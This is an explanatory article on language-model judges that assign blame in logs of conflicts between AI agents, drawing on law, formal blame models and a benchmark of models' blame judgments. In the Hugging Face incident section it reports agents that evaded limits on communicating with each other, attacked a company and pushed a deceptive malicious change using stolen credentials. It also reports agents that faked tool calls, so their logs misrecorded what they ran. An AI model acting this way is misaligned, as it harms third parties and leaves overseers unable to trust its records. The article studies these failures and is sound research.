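# Language-model judges for assigning blame in logs of multi-agent conflicts

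## What does a language-model judge of a conflict log do?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that people have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and given a goal, leaving it to choose its own steps. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, define AI agents as software that can make plans that suit its context in environments that are not fully predictable.

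Agents working in the same environment often share an owner and divide up a job. Gabison and Xian also describe agents that act for different principals (the people or companies that delegate the tasks) and may compete as well as collaborate. For example, two companies' agents might try to book the same delivery slot or the same hours on a computer. If they clash and one of them does damage, both owners will want to know how it happened.

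Most agent systems keep a log, a time-ordered record of what the agents wrote and did. Another language model, the judge, can read the log of a dispute and return a verdict on who escalated it, meaning who made it more hostile or harmful. The agents in the dispute are the parties.

Blame for an agent's actions can have financial consequences. Gabison and Xian explain that under US law, a court that treats an agent's work as a service will usually ask whether anyone failed to take reasonable care. The principal may be liable for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly, and in some relationships for the agent's wrongs even if the principal was careful. A language-model judge's verdict about an agent doesn't settle these legal questions, though it may influence what everyone involved believes happened.

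### An example log

Agents A and B work for different owners and book time on a shared computing cluster, a group of machines that many users take turns on. The log of their dispute has six entries:

1. A cancels B's booking, as the rules permit.
2. B asks for it back.
3. A cancels B's next booking and writes "Plan better."
4. B threatens to block A.
5. A replies "Go ahead."
6. B locks A out, which the rules forbid.

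Only B broke a rule. B also struck the first blow, meaning the first act in the log that openly attacks the other party or breaks a rule. B's threat at step 4 comes before anything comparable from A. But step 3 is hard to read as neutral, because B had just asked for its booking back, and A took away another one and taunted B. That is a provocation, an earlier act, often permitted or mild in tone, that makes a hostile reply more likely.

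A is a provocateur if it did this to make B escalate first, but the six entries don't show whether that was A's purpose. A may have had an urgent job to run and a brusque way of writing. Even someone who knew A's purpose would need a rule for weighing a permitted provocation against a forbidden reply to assign blame.

### Why people give logs to a model

A person can easily read a six-line log unaided, but the logs that agents produce in practice can be far longer. The best documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents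 and over 70,000 messages and files on their shared message board. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research.

The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about fifty hours to read one million tokens of ordinary prose.

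So they delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches across the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. The model went through the transcripts one context window (the text it can take in at once) at a time. For each window, it listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained them and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to parts of the transcripts, and wrote up what they found. The humans read selected passages and spot-checked where they could, but this was difficult because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and single messages made little sense out of context.

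METR reports that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors. They also say that without AI help, an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

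One fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent's transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocent-looking description. The model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. This observation comes from a hurried investigation, not a controlled measurement, but a model that accepts an agent's excuses when reading its transcript would judge disputes poorly.

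About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

The incident is an example of scale more than of conflict, since the agents on the board mostly cooperated. In one exception, an agent found that someone had changed a shared repository despite the "hold" it had posted, and concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malign. The investigators asked an analysis agent to look for anything interesting, and it found examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up under scrutiny. Nobody tested the model by asking it who was to blame for a quarrel and comparing its answers with a known truth.

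### From log to verdict

A person or a program has to prepare the log before a judge reads it, and some of the verdict may depend on how they do this, including how they order the events. The Hugging Face transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of about 12 seconds and a maximum error of about nine hours. A 12-second error matters little in a history of a four-day incident, but if two agents answer each other within seconds, it could be enough to place a reply before the action that provoked it.

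Names in a log can also be wrong. On the same message board, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off a response it had not intended. Recorded actions can differ from what took place. In at least 96 of the transcripts, around 7%, the agent had faked tool calls, so the record showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a judge that has only the log cannot be more accurate than the log.

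The judge receives instructions along with the log. These may be as short as "Which agent escalated?", or they may define escalation, state the cluster's rules and list the permitted answers. The rules are easy to forget, but if neither the instructions nor the log includes them, a judge of the example cannot determine that A was allowed to cancel at step 1 and that B was not allowed to lock A out at step 6.

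The model then processes the instructions and log as a single text and generates its answer piece by piece, often writing out some reasoning first. Unless the instructions ask for it, the judge does not establish the facts in a separate step before weighing them. Details irrelevant to who did what can therefore influence the result. Gabison and Xian list two related weaknesses among those known in language-model agents: their behaviour varies when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and distracting context can sway them. They are writing about agents that carry out tasks, but a judge is also a language model and may have the same weaknesses.

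Three such influences matter especially for disputes:

- A position effect is a change of verdict caused by the order in which the parties or the answer options are presented.
- A verbosity effect is a change of verdict caused by how much a party writes.
- A narrator effect is a change of verdict caused by which party is presented as the one telling the story.

In the cluster case, the judge would show a position effect if it answered "B" when the instructions offered "A or B" and "A" when they offered "B or A". It would show a verbosity effect if its verdict changed when B added three paragraphs of explanation, with no new facts, to its request at step 2. It would show a narrator effect if it named a different culprit when B's owner appeared to be reporting the same six events. The size of these effects should be measured for each model and each kind of case.

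The form of the judge's verdict depends on its instructions. The simplest verdict names one culprit. This is easy to act on and to score, but it forces a choice even when both parties contributed. A judge that names B for the lockout, for example, cannot also mention the two cancellations. Shares of blame, such as 40% to A and 60% to B, can reflect both, but they look more exact than they are because there is no way to show that 60% is right and 55% is wrong.

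A judge can also return a step number, which is useful to an engineer who wants to know where to intervene. The question has to be precise, because the first open attack occurred at step 4 but the act that broke the rules was step 6. If asked for the decisive step, the one without which the bad outcome would not have followed, the judge might well choose step 3. That answer depends on a guess about what B would have done if A had left the next booking alone.

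Finally, the instructions can allow the judge to answer "cannot tell". On these six entries, that is the right answer to whether A meant to provoke B, but not to who locked whom out, which the entries record. A judge without this option has to guess when the evidence is insufficient, and readers can't tell its guess from a well-founded verdict.

### One action at a time, or the whole sequence

A simpler way to use a model on a conflict log is to show it each action alone and ask whether that action is hostile. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They placed 25 agents in a simulated town, split them into two groups and, in some runs, repeatedly gave them the belief that the other group threatened their safety and livelihood, or their values and traditions. Forty runs, each lasting three simulated days, produced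 527,387 logged actions in total. The researchers then had a separate model, a 2024 version of Mistral-Large, classify the actions. In each prompt, they described one action between a member of each group and asked whether it was hostile, which they defined as aggressive, harmful or hateful, with threats and verbal attacks among the examples.

This made sense because the researchers wanted to measure how much hostility each kind of threat produced, which required asking the same question in the same way half a million times. They accounted for the order of events afterwards, in a statistical analysis of hostile actions added up by the hour. Hostility carried over modestly from one hour to the next, while friendly or neutral contact between the groups was associated with less hostility in the following hour. These findings are averages and do not identify who began any particular quarrel,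 which the study was not designed to do.

Applying the same prompt to the cluster log shows the difficulty. Step 4 is a threat, so it counts as hostile, and step 6 very probably does too. Steps 1 and 2 look like routine business. Step 3 could go either way, and step 5 is just two words that could be encouragement if read alone. The tally is then two hostile acts for B and one or none for A. An owner who treated the tally as a verdict would conclude that B attacked a more or less blameless neighbour.

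How the log divides events into entries also matters. One of the example hostile actions in Abdurahman and colleagues' paper puts a late arrival, an interruption, a plan to dismantle the other group and several verbal attacks under one label. Step 3 of the cluster log similarly combines a permitted cancellation with a two-word remark, and each looks more innocent separately than the two do together.

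A judge that reads the entire sequence can connect the entries. It can recognize that the second cancellation followed a request for redress and that "Go ahead." answered a threat. It then has the information to blame A or to decide that nothing A did excused the lockout. But the longer text also makes the result more open to influence from order, length and narration.

A judge has to read a very long log in parts. Searches like the ones in the Hugging Face investigation cover one context window at a time, and each window starts at an arbitrary point. A window that started at step 4 would show a threat, a short reply and a lockout, but everything A did to bring them about would be in the previous window.

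### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to have tested a judge on logs of disputes between AI agents with different owners, where one agent provoked the other, and checked its verdicts against an agreed answer. The available evidence comes from four related kinds of data, each of which lacks some feature of the cluster case.

Arguments between Wikipedia editors are real disputes that turn hostile as they go on, but the parties are people and nearly everything they do to each other is talk. When people describe their disputes on Reddit, other users give opinions on who was in the wrong, and a model's blame judgments can be compared with those opinions. However, the judge usually has one side's account instead of a log. Failed runs of cooperating agents are much closer in form to multi-agent conflict logs, because they include long records of messages and tool use in which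 someone has marked the step where things went wrong. But these agents share a goal, so a mistake in such a run isn't a provocation.

The remaining source is research in which models pick the better of two chatbot answers. This research involves no disputes, but it is useful because an experimenter can swap the order of the answers, or pad one of them, without changing the substance, and count how often the verdict changes. These counts do not show whether the same model would be swayed as often when judging two sides of a conflict.

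## What makes an agent to blame for escalation?

A judge needs a rule, stated or unstated, for deciding from a sequence of acts who escalated a dispute. At least four rules are plausible, and they lead to different answers for the cluster log, in which A cancelled two of B's bookings and B finally locked A out.

| Rule: blame ... | Step | Party |
|---|---|---|
| the first blow | 4, the threat | B |
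| the first provocation | 1 or 3, a cancellation | A |
| the largest single step up | 6, the lockout | B |
| the act whose removal would most have lowered the chance of harm | 6, or 3 if the harmful act itself doesn't count | B or A |

The first-blow rule is the easiest to apply, because a judge can read the entries in order and stop at the first open attack or broken rule. But the difference between an open attack and a rude remark isn't always clear. If "Plan better." counts as an attack, the first blow moves to step 3 and A becomes the culprit.

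A rule that blames the first provocation needs a threshold for how much an act must raise the chance of a hostile reply. Step 1 took something from B, so it presumably raised that chance a little, but B answered with a polite request. A judge that requires a substantial increase would choose step 3. Without a threshold, a judge could blame any earlier act that annoyed the other party, including acts that every user of a shared cluster must be free to perform.

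To find the largest step up, a judge needs a scale of severity. Suppose the first cancellation rates 2 out of 10, the second one with its taunt 4, the threat 5 and the lockout 9. The lockout is then the largest step, from 5 to 9. A scale that rated only the tone of the messages might miss it, since B could lock A out without sending a message. The rule also favours a party that reaches the same severity in many small steps.

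Taken literally, the removal rule almost always picks out the last act. Without step 6, for example, there is no lockout. To learn how the dispute got that far, an engineer would leave out the harmful act and compare the earlier ones. Step 3 is then the most likely answer, but step 5 is also plausible, because B may have been bluffing until A dared it to go ahead.

### Where the quarrel begins

All of these rules require agreement on which events belong to the dispute. Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson argued in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967) that people in a quarrel often lack this agreement. They used "punctuation" to mean dividing a continuous exchange into causes and effects. In an example from Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation*, a husband says he withdraws because his wife nags, and she says she nags because he withdraws. *Punctuation*, in the Encyclopedia of Couple and Family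 Therapy, describes this as treating a circle of events as a line in which each event causes the next.

The two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about what caused what. *Rediscovering Interpersonal Punctuation* (2023), an article for psychotherapists, describes a couple who agree that he had an affair, that she had become distant and that he used to criticise how she spent her days, but disagree about which of these caused the others. According to the article, any story can start at an earlier point, and people tend to choose a starting point that makes them look better.

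Likewise, A's owner would begin with the threat at step 4, and B's owner with the cancellation at step 1. A's owner might then answer that B had been taking more than its share of the cluster all week, which would make step 1 a reply too. No entry in the log would contradict this, because somebody chose to start the log at step 1.

A log with reliable times shows the order of events, which rules out some accounts of a conflict. For example, B's threat at step 4 can't have caused the cancellation at step 3. The claim that every starting point is arbitrary therefore seems too strong for a log, though it fits a long marriage, where the nagging and the withdrawal have happened so often that nobody could find the first instance. A judge can correct a party that gets the order of recorded events wrong, but it can't establish that nothing relevant happened before the log began.

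Therapists can also avoid deciding who started a conflict. In one case in the article, a wife called her husband indifferent and he blamed her constant pestering. The therapist had them agree on a plan for their child's homework. A language-model judge instructed to name a culprit can't avoid that decision.

### Aggressors and provocateurs in criminal law

A person who starts a fight generally loses the right to plead self-defence, so courts have to decide who started it. US law has two exceptions, according to a criminal-law textbook on Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The initial aggressor may still plead self-defence if the other person responded with excessive force, or if the aggressor withdrew and the other person continued the fight.

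A defendant can also lose the defence through provocation, but jurisdictions differ on what counts. The Connecticut Judicial Branch's jury instruction requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant specifically intended to provoke the other person into using physical force. Law of Self Defense's *Criminal Jury Instructions for the District of Columbia* contains a broader optional passage, under which knowingly and unnecessarily entering a situation, in conscious disregard of a substantial risk of provoking violence, can be enough. However, that instruction excludes mere words. By that standard, B's threat and A's "Go ahead." would not count as provocation, but A's cancellations could, because they are acts.

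Evidence from before the fight can matter too. The New York City Bar Association (2023) cites *People v. Petty*, a 2006 case in which New York's highest court held that a dead victim's earlier threats against the defendant are admissible to show that the victim was the initial aggressor. This applies even if nobody had told the defendant about the threats, since a threat may indicate an intention to carry it out. An agent's written reasoning could be useful evidence in a similar way. If A had noted privately that it wanted to bait B, the note would help a judge interpret step 3, even though B could not have reacted to it.

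*Provocateurs* (Ferzan, 2021) draws the most useful legal distinction for the cluster case, between initial aggressors and provocateurs. An initial aggressor gives up the right not to be hit back, so the defender's response is permissible. A provocateur also gives up the right of self-defence, but people who attack in response to the provocation still do wrong. In one example, taken from a judge's opinion, a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at a civil rights leader's funeral, the mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them. He can't plead self-defence, and the mourners weren't entitled to attack him.

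If the cluster dispute works in the same way, A's provocation does not make B's lockout permissible, but it does take away A's right to complain about the lockout or to retaliate, for instance by deleting B's files.

Ferzan also proposes that provocateurs forfeit the right to defend themselves only if they were aware of the risk of inciting an attack and had no adequate justification for creating it. She shows why a rule based only on what set the other person off would be too broad, using an example from the legal scholar Paul Robinson. A man paints his house a colour that enrages his neighbour, and under such a rule he would lose his right to defend himself.

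### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The legal categories are mostly all or nothing, but computer scientists have proposed definitions that express the degree of blame as a number. These definitions start from a causal model, which is a list of variables (such as whether A cancelled and whether B locked A out) with equations for how each depends on the others. One can then change a variable and work out what would have happened.

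*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. An act that isn't a cause of the outcome has responsibility 0.

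Suppose the lockout required both A's second cancellation and B's decision to act on its threat. Each then has responsibility 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total. If instead either of A's two cancellations would have been enough to provoke B, each cancellation has responsibility 1/2. Judged separately, A's acts now look less serious because A provoked B more often than necessary. Treating everything A did as a single choice, whether to provoke B, removes this oddity.

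Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whatever the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame using the agent's beliefs. An act's degree of blame is its expected responsibility, which is the average of its responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

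We can do the same calculation for A just before step 3, using invented probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will lock it out whatever happens, a 50% chance that B will do so only after another cancellation, and a 40% chance that B never will. Cancelling makes a difference only in the second case, where A's responsibility is 1, so A's degree of blame is 0.5.

Neither definition considers intentions or what else the agent could have done, and Chockler and Halpern say that a moral judgment needs both.

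### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives and what they would have cost. They define the blameworthiness of an act, compared with one alternative, as

δ × (N − max(C(a′) − C(a), 0)) / N

- a is what the agent did, and a′ is something else it could have done.
- δ (delta) is how much more likely the bad outcome was after a than after a′. If it was no more likely, δ is 0.
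- C(a) and C(a′) are the expected costs of the two acts to the agent, such as effort, time or danger.
- max(C(a′) − C(a), 0) is the extra cost of choosing the alternative, or 0 if there was none.
- N is a number greater than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the costs matter.

An agent usually has several alternatives. Its blameworthiness is the highest score that any of them produces.

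The cost term is there because people don't normally blame someone for refusing to make a huge sacrifice. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on Bob's choice to do nothing, so δ is 1. But Bob's score is close to 0 if N is not much larger than the cost of saving Tom.

All the figures in the following lockout calculation are invented, and N is 10. A's second cancellation raises the chance of a lockout from 0.1 to 0.6, and A would have lost 1 by holding back. B's choice at step 6 raises the chance from 0 to 1, and B would have lost 4 by holding back, perhaps because its job would have finished late.

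| Act | Chance of lockout with the act | Chance without it | δ | Extra cost of restraint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's second cancellation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.45 |
| B's lockout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 × 6/10 = 0.60 |
| B's lockout, if restraint cost more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 × 4/10 = 0.40 |

If B would have lost 4 by showing restraint, it is more blameworthy than A. The order reverses once that loss exceeds 5.5, so A is more blameworthy if B would have lost 6. A judge can't determine from the six entries whether the actual loss would have been above or below 5.5, and B's owner, who is best placed to know, has a reason to exaggerate it.

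The choice of N can also change which agent is more to blame. With B's cost at 6, raising N from 10 to 12 gives A a blameworthiness of about 0.46 and B 0.50, so B is again the more blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the weight of cost as somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. That is reasonable for a theory of how people judge, but two judges who agree on every probability and cost could still blame different agents if they choose different values of N.

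A judge can also get the score wrong by missing an alternative the agent had. Suppose the cluster had a human administrator, and B could have asked for help at a cost of 2 instead of quietly accepting its loss at a cost of 6. Asking would also have prevented the lockout, so B's score becomes 0.80. A judge that overlooked the administrator would have given B 0.40.

### Blame for a group

The formula can assign almost no blame to any individual when many agents contribute to the same harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do, and the fish die out. Since no fisherman could expect to change the outcome by himself, each has a score near 0, even though the group caused the fish to die out.

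A dispute between two agents can have the same structure. If A has good reason to think B will lock it out whatever A does, provoking B changes nothing, so A's δ is 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first. They estimate how much less likely the harm would have been if the members had coordinated, then lower the score according to how hard coordinating would have been. Fishermen who share no language could hardly have agreed on a limit, so the group bears little blame. A and B were already exchanging messages, so they could probably have agreed to swap bookings easily.

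Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain or cost. An agent's share is the amount by which it raises the group's score when agents join one by one, averaged over every possible joining order. They show that this is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's score, renaming the agents doesn't change their shares, and if an agent adds at least as much to every group's score in one case as in another, its share is at least as large in the first case.

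With two agents there are two orders. This example uses the earlier scores of 0.45 for A alone and 0.60 for B alone, treats the agents as having each made a single choice at the same moment, and adds an invented score of 0.80 for the pair. A adds 0.45 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.325. B adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, so its share is 0.475. Unlike the scores in the table, these are true shares and could support a verdict such as "41% A, 59% B".

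But treating the choices as simultaneous ignores the most important fact about the dispute, that B was replying to A. Friedenberg and Halpern restrict their definition to one action per agent and leave sequences of actions to later work. They mention that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value in 2016 to legal cases in which the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did. They also report an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared group blame to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so there may be no fact about how much each one contributed.

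### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in this calculation, 0.6 and 0.1, don't appear in any log, and it is unclear whose estimates to use. If we use the agent's own beliefs, an agent that never considered the consequences gets a score of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject using the person's own beliefs for a driver who has drunk several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely, and for a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug. They would use the probabilities that the person should have had. We can consult textbooks and other doctors to judge what a doctor should have known, but it is much less clear what an AI agent should have known about how a stranger's agent would react to a taunt.

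The 0.1 is even harder to estimate because it describes what would have happened at step 3 without the second cancellation. A judge can only guess at it from the log. If the agents are still available, counterfactual replay could replace the guess with a count by running the interaction again with that one act changed.

The causal question can still have more than one answer. Causal questions are often harder with several agents because the agents' strategies depend on one another (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games*). Removing one cancellation and keeping everything else the same may well make a lockout less likely. But if A had a standing policy of never cancelling twice, B might have learned to rely on it and booked far more of the cluster, which could have led to a different quarrel.

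The causal model is also a choice. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a review of this approach, Halpern (2018) says that two closely related models can give different causes for the same outcome, and that there isn't necessarily a right one. Smoking can't be a cause of a man's lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. Likewise, A's provocation can't be a cause in a model of the cluster dispute that starts at step 4. Formal models therefore don't solve the problem of punctuation, but whoever builds one has to write down where the quarrel starts, so others can object.

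### Whether intent to provoke should count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula has no term for intention, which they define separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one doesn't intend that death, because they would have diverted it even if the other track had been empty.

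For step 3, the test is whether A would have cancelled the booking even if that could not have affected B's behaviour. If A had an urgent job to run, it would have cancelled anyway, so it did not intend the lockout. If the cancellation had no other use, A probably did intend the lockout. A judge could check the cluster's records to see whether A ran anything in the slot it took. An empty slot would not prove that A intended the lockout, because A's job might have failed to start.

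Intent hardly changes the score. If A had no use for the slot and would have lost nothing by holding back, its blameworthiness would rise from 0.45 to 0.50, still below B's 0.60. An agent that set out to trap its neighbour therefore scores almost the same as one that was only busy and inconsiderate.

A more extreme case comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a third man, Black, would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died anyway, so Jones's blameworthiness score for the death is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, noting that in realistic cases nobody can be certain of the backup plan. The score is still a poor basis for judging provocateurs. An agent that deliberately baits a neighbour it knows to be aggressive may change the odds of escalation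 very little, but most people would want its purpose to count. It is better to treat intent as a separate finding, as Connecticut's instruction does, than to expect the score to reflect it.

### Whether a foreseeable reply is excused

In the formula, the more likely B is to react badly, the larger A's δ becomes. Used alone, the formula would reward owners for running irritable agents, since anyone who cancelled one of their bookings would share the blame for what came next.

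Ferzan describes a debate between the legal philosophers Antony Duff and Michael Moore about whether people must take account of the wrongs they make easier for others to commit. Duff thinks a doctor who prescribes contraceptives may disregard the possibility that they will make underage sex easier, unless her purpose is to encourage it. Moore thinks people must often take account of such wrongs. Ferzan partly agrees with each. She thinks people may leave their homes even if they know that a bully is waiting for them, but may not ignore every foreseeable wrong by someone else. On this view, agent A could cancel B's booking to make room for an urgent job, knowing that B might lash out, but it would lack that justification if it didn't need the slot.

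None of this excuses B. It could have stopped at step 6, so its δ is 1 however predictable its reaction was. A's provocation can lower B's score only through the cost term, by raising the cost of restraint. The lost bookings may have raised it, but the taunt did not unless being insulted counts as a cost to an AI agent, which is hard to justify.

Deception by A could reduce B's blame. If A had told B, convincingly and falsely, that it was about to delete B's files, B might reasonably have put the cost of restraint at 8. B's score would drop to 0.20, less than half of A's 0.45. The log entry for step 6 would be the same, so a judge would have to check whether A's claim was true, and whether B had reason to believe it, before deciding how much to blame B for the lockout.

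## How closely do models' blame judgments match people's?

People usually ask a model judge who was to blame, without giving it probabilities or costs. To check its answers, researchers usually ask people about the same cases and count how often the model agrees with them.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions. Each question describes an event with a bad outcome and asks how much one of the people involved should be either held responsible or blamed for it. The possible answers are "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Responsibility and blame have separate questions because someone can be accountable for an outcome and still have a good excuse.

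Of these questions, 4,776 come from stories that Yu and colleagues constructed. In one, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and a subordinate soldier know this, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. By varying details such as who knew what, the researchers turned eleven plots into 472 stories, each in Chinese and English.

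The other 2,863 questions come from disputes that people posted on Reddit. One model rewrote each post as a short, neutral, third-person story, and another checked the result. This removes the original narrator's voice, a possible source of narrator effects.

Yu and colleagues also recorded five facts about each person, which they took from psychological theories of blame and call dimensions:

- Intention: did the person act deliberately?
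- Voluntariness: did the person act freely, without coercion, orders or strong pressure?
- Foreknowledge: did the person know what would happen, or should they have foreseen it?
- Controllability: did the person have the practical means to prevent the outcome?
- Obligation: did the person have a duty to prevent it?

The intention dimension covers whether an agent meant to act, not why, so it can't distinguish an agent that meant to provoke another from one that was busy with its own work. Provocation has no dimension of its own. The closest is voluntariness, if being provoked counts as pressure on B.

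The eleven plots are about events such as traffic accidents, mistakes at work and harmful orders, and none involves one party provoking another. Some of the Reddit stories probably do, but Yu and colleagues don't report results for those separately.

### How the models scored

Accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's answer exactly matched the human experts' answer. The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares how the model and the experts ranked the people in a story by blame. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the experts assign the general low blame, the soldier medium and the platoon leader high, and a model answers "no", "low" and "medium", the model's accuracy is 0 but its rank correlation is 1.

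Yu and colleagues prompted each model in four ways and averaged the results. They themselves ran 23 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and used nine others through the developers' services.

| | Responsibility, accuracy | Blame, accuracy | Responsibility, rank correlation | Blame, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each measure | 56.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.0% (Grok-4.3) | 0.588 (Step-3.7-flash) | 0.702 (Grok-4.3) |
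| Average of the nine models reached through developers | 54.5% | 52.6% | 0.529 | 0.636 |
| Average of the 23 open models | 38.6% | 34.8% | 0.276 | 0.307 |
| Fixed rule applied to the five dimensions | 33.5% | 46.9% | 0.303 | 0.368 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | about 41% | about 31% | 0 | 0 |

The average open model did worse on responsibility questions than a program that always gives the same answer. Very small models pull this average down. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), matched the experts on only about 14% of these questions, while random guessing among four answers would match 25%. Larger open models generally agreed with the experts more, but they were also trained differently. Most of the nine other models are the cheaper members of their families, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current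 models might score higher.

The fixed rule did better on blame than most open models, but it was given the correct values of the five dimensions, while the models had to work them out from the story.

Another baseline was mBERT, an older and much smaller language model that Yu and colleagues trained on 90% of the questions and tested on the rest. On the Reddit stories, it matched the experts' blame answers about 63% of the time, slightly more often than Grok-4.3 at 60%. mBERT's score may be inflated because Yu and colleagues describe a random split, which could have put the Chinese version of a story in the training set and the English version in the test set. Even so, a high score on the Reddit questions is weak evidence that a model reasons well about blame.

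Asking a model to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%. Telling it to consider the five dimensions helped less (41.9%), and asking it to review its first answer didn't help (40.3%).

When a judge has to name a culprit, ranking the parties correctly matters more than matching the exact level of blame. The most relevant stories for a two-party dispute are those with just two people, such as an intern and a supervisor. The rank correlation for each of these stories is 1 if the model gets the order right, −1 if it reverses it, and apparently 0 if there is a tie. GPT-5-mini had the best average on blame, 0.500, so correct orders outnumbered reversed ones by about 50 in every 100 stories. That could mean 65 correct, 15 reversed and 20 tied. A judge with that record would be useful for a first opinion, but an owner facing a large bill would want a more accurate one.

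The difference between responsibility and blame also appears in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions. Models and people hardly differed on whether a patient was responsible for a harmful behaviour, but they agreed less on more morally loaded questions. On those questions, models that don't reason before answering assigned notably less responsibility than people did. A judge with the same tendency might identify A's cancellation as a contributing cause of the lockout but blame A less for it than people would.

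### Reading and shifting the dimensions inside a model

Yu and colleagues also examined the internal states of five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it recalculates at each layer. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden state from which a model was about to produce its verdict. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the person in the story acted deliberately.

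For the constructed stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven of the eight settings and tested it on the eighth, so it could not succeed by memorising plots. Probes for intention and obligation approached 90% accuracy in the three largest models, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for foreknowledge were less accurate, particularly in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the results depended on a real link between the hidden states and the dimensions. Much of the information was present before the models wrote any reasoning.

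A model could contain this information without using it in its verdict, so Yu and colleagues also tried changing it. A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction makes the probe more confident that, for example, the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The researchers removed the part of this direction that overlapped with the other probes, then recorded the model's verdict after adding a fixed amount of the remainder to the hidden state and after subtracting the same amount. If the original verdict was "medium", the test succeeded only if blame rose with the addition and fell with the subtraction. Verdicts of "no" and "high" can move only one way, so the researchers tested only that change.

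The researchers then compared the effect with equally large shifts in a random direction and in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A dimension passed if it succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions in every comparison. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the researchers made the change 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. Controllability passed least often. Foreknowledge affected both kinds of verdict in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models. That difference could matter for provocation, where much of A's blame depends on whether it could foresee B's reply. However, a dimension that fails the test may still affect a model's verdicts.

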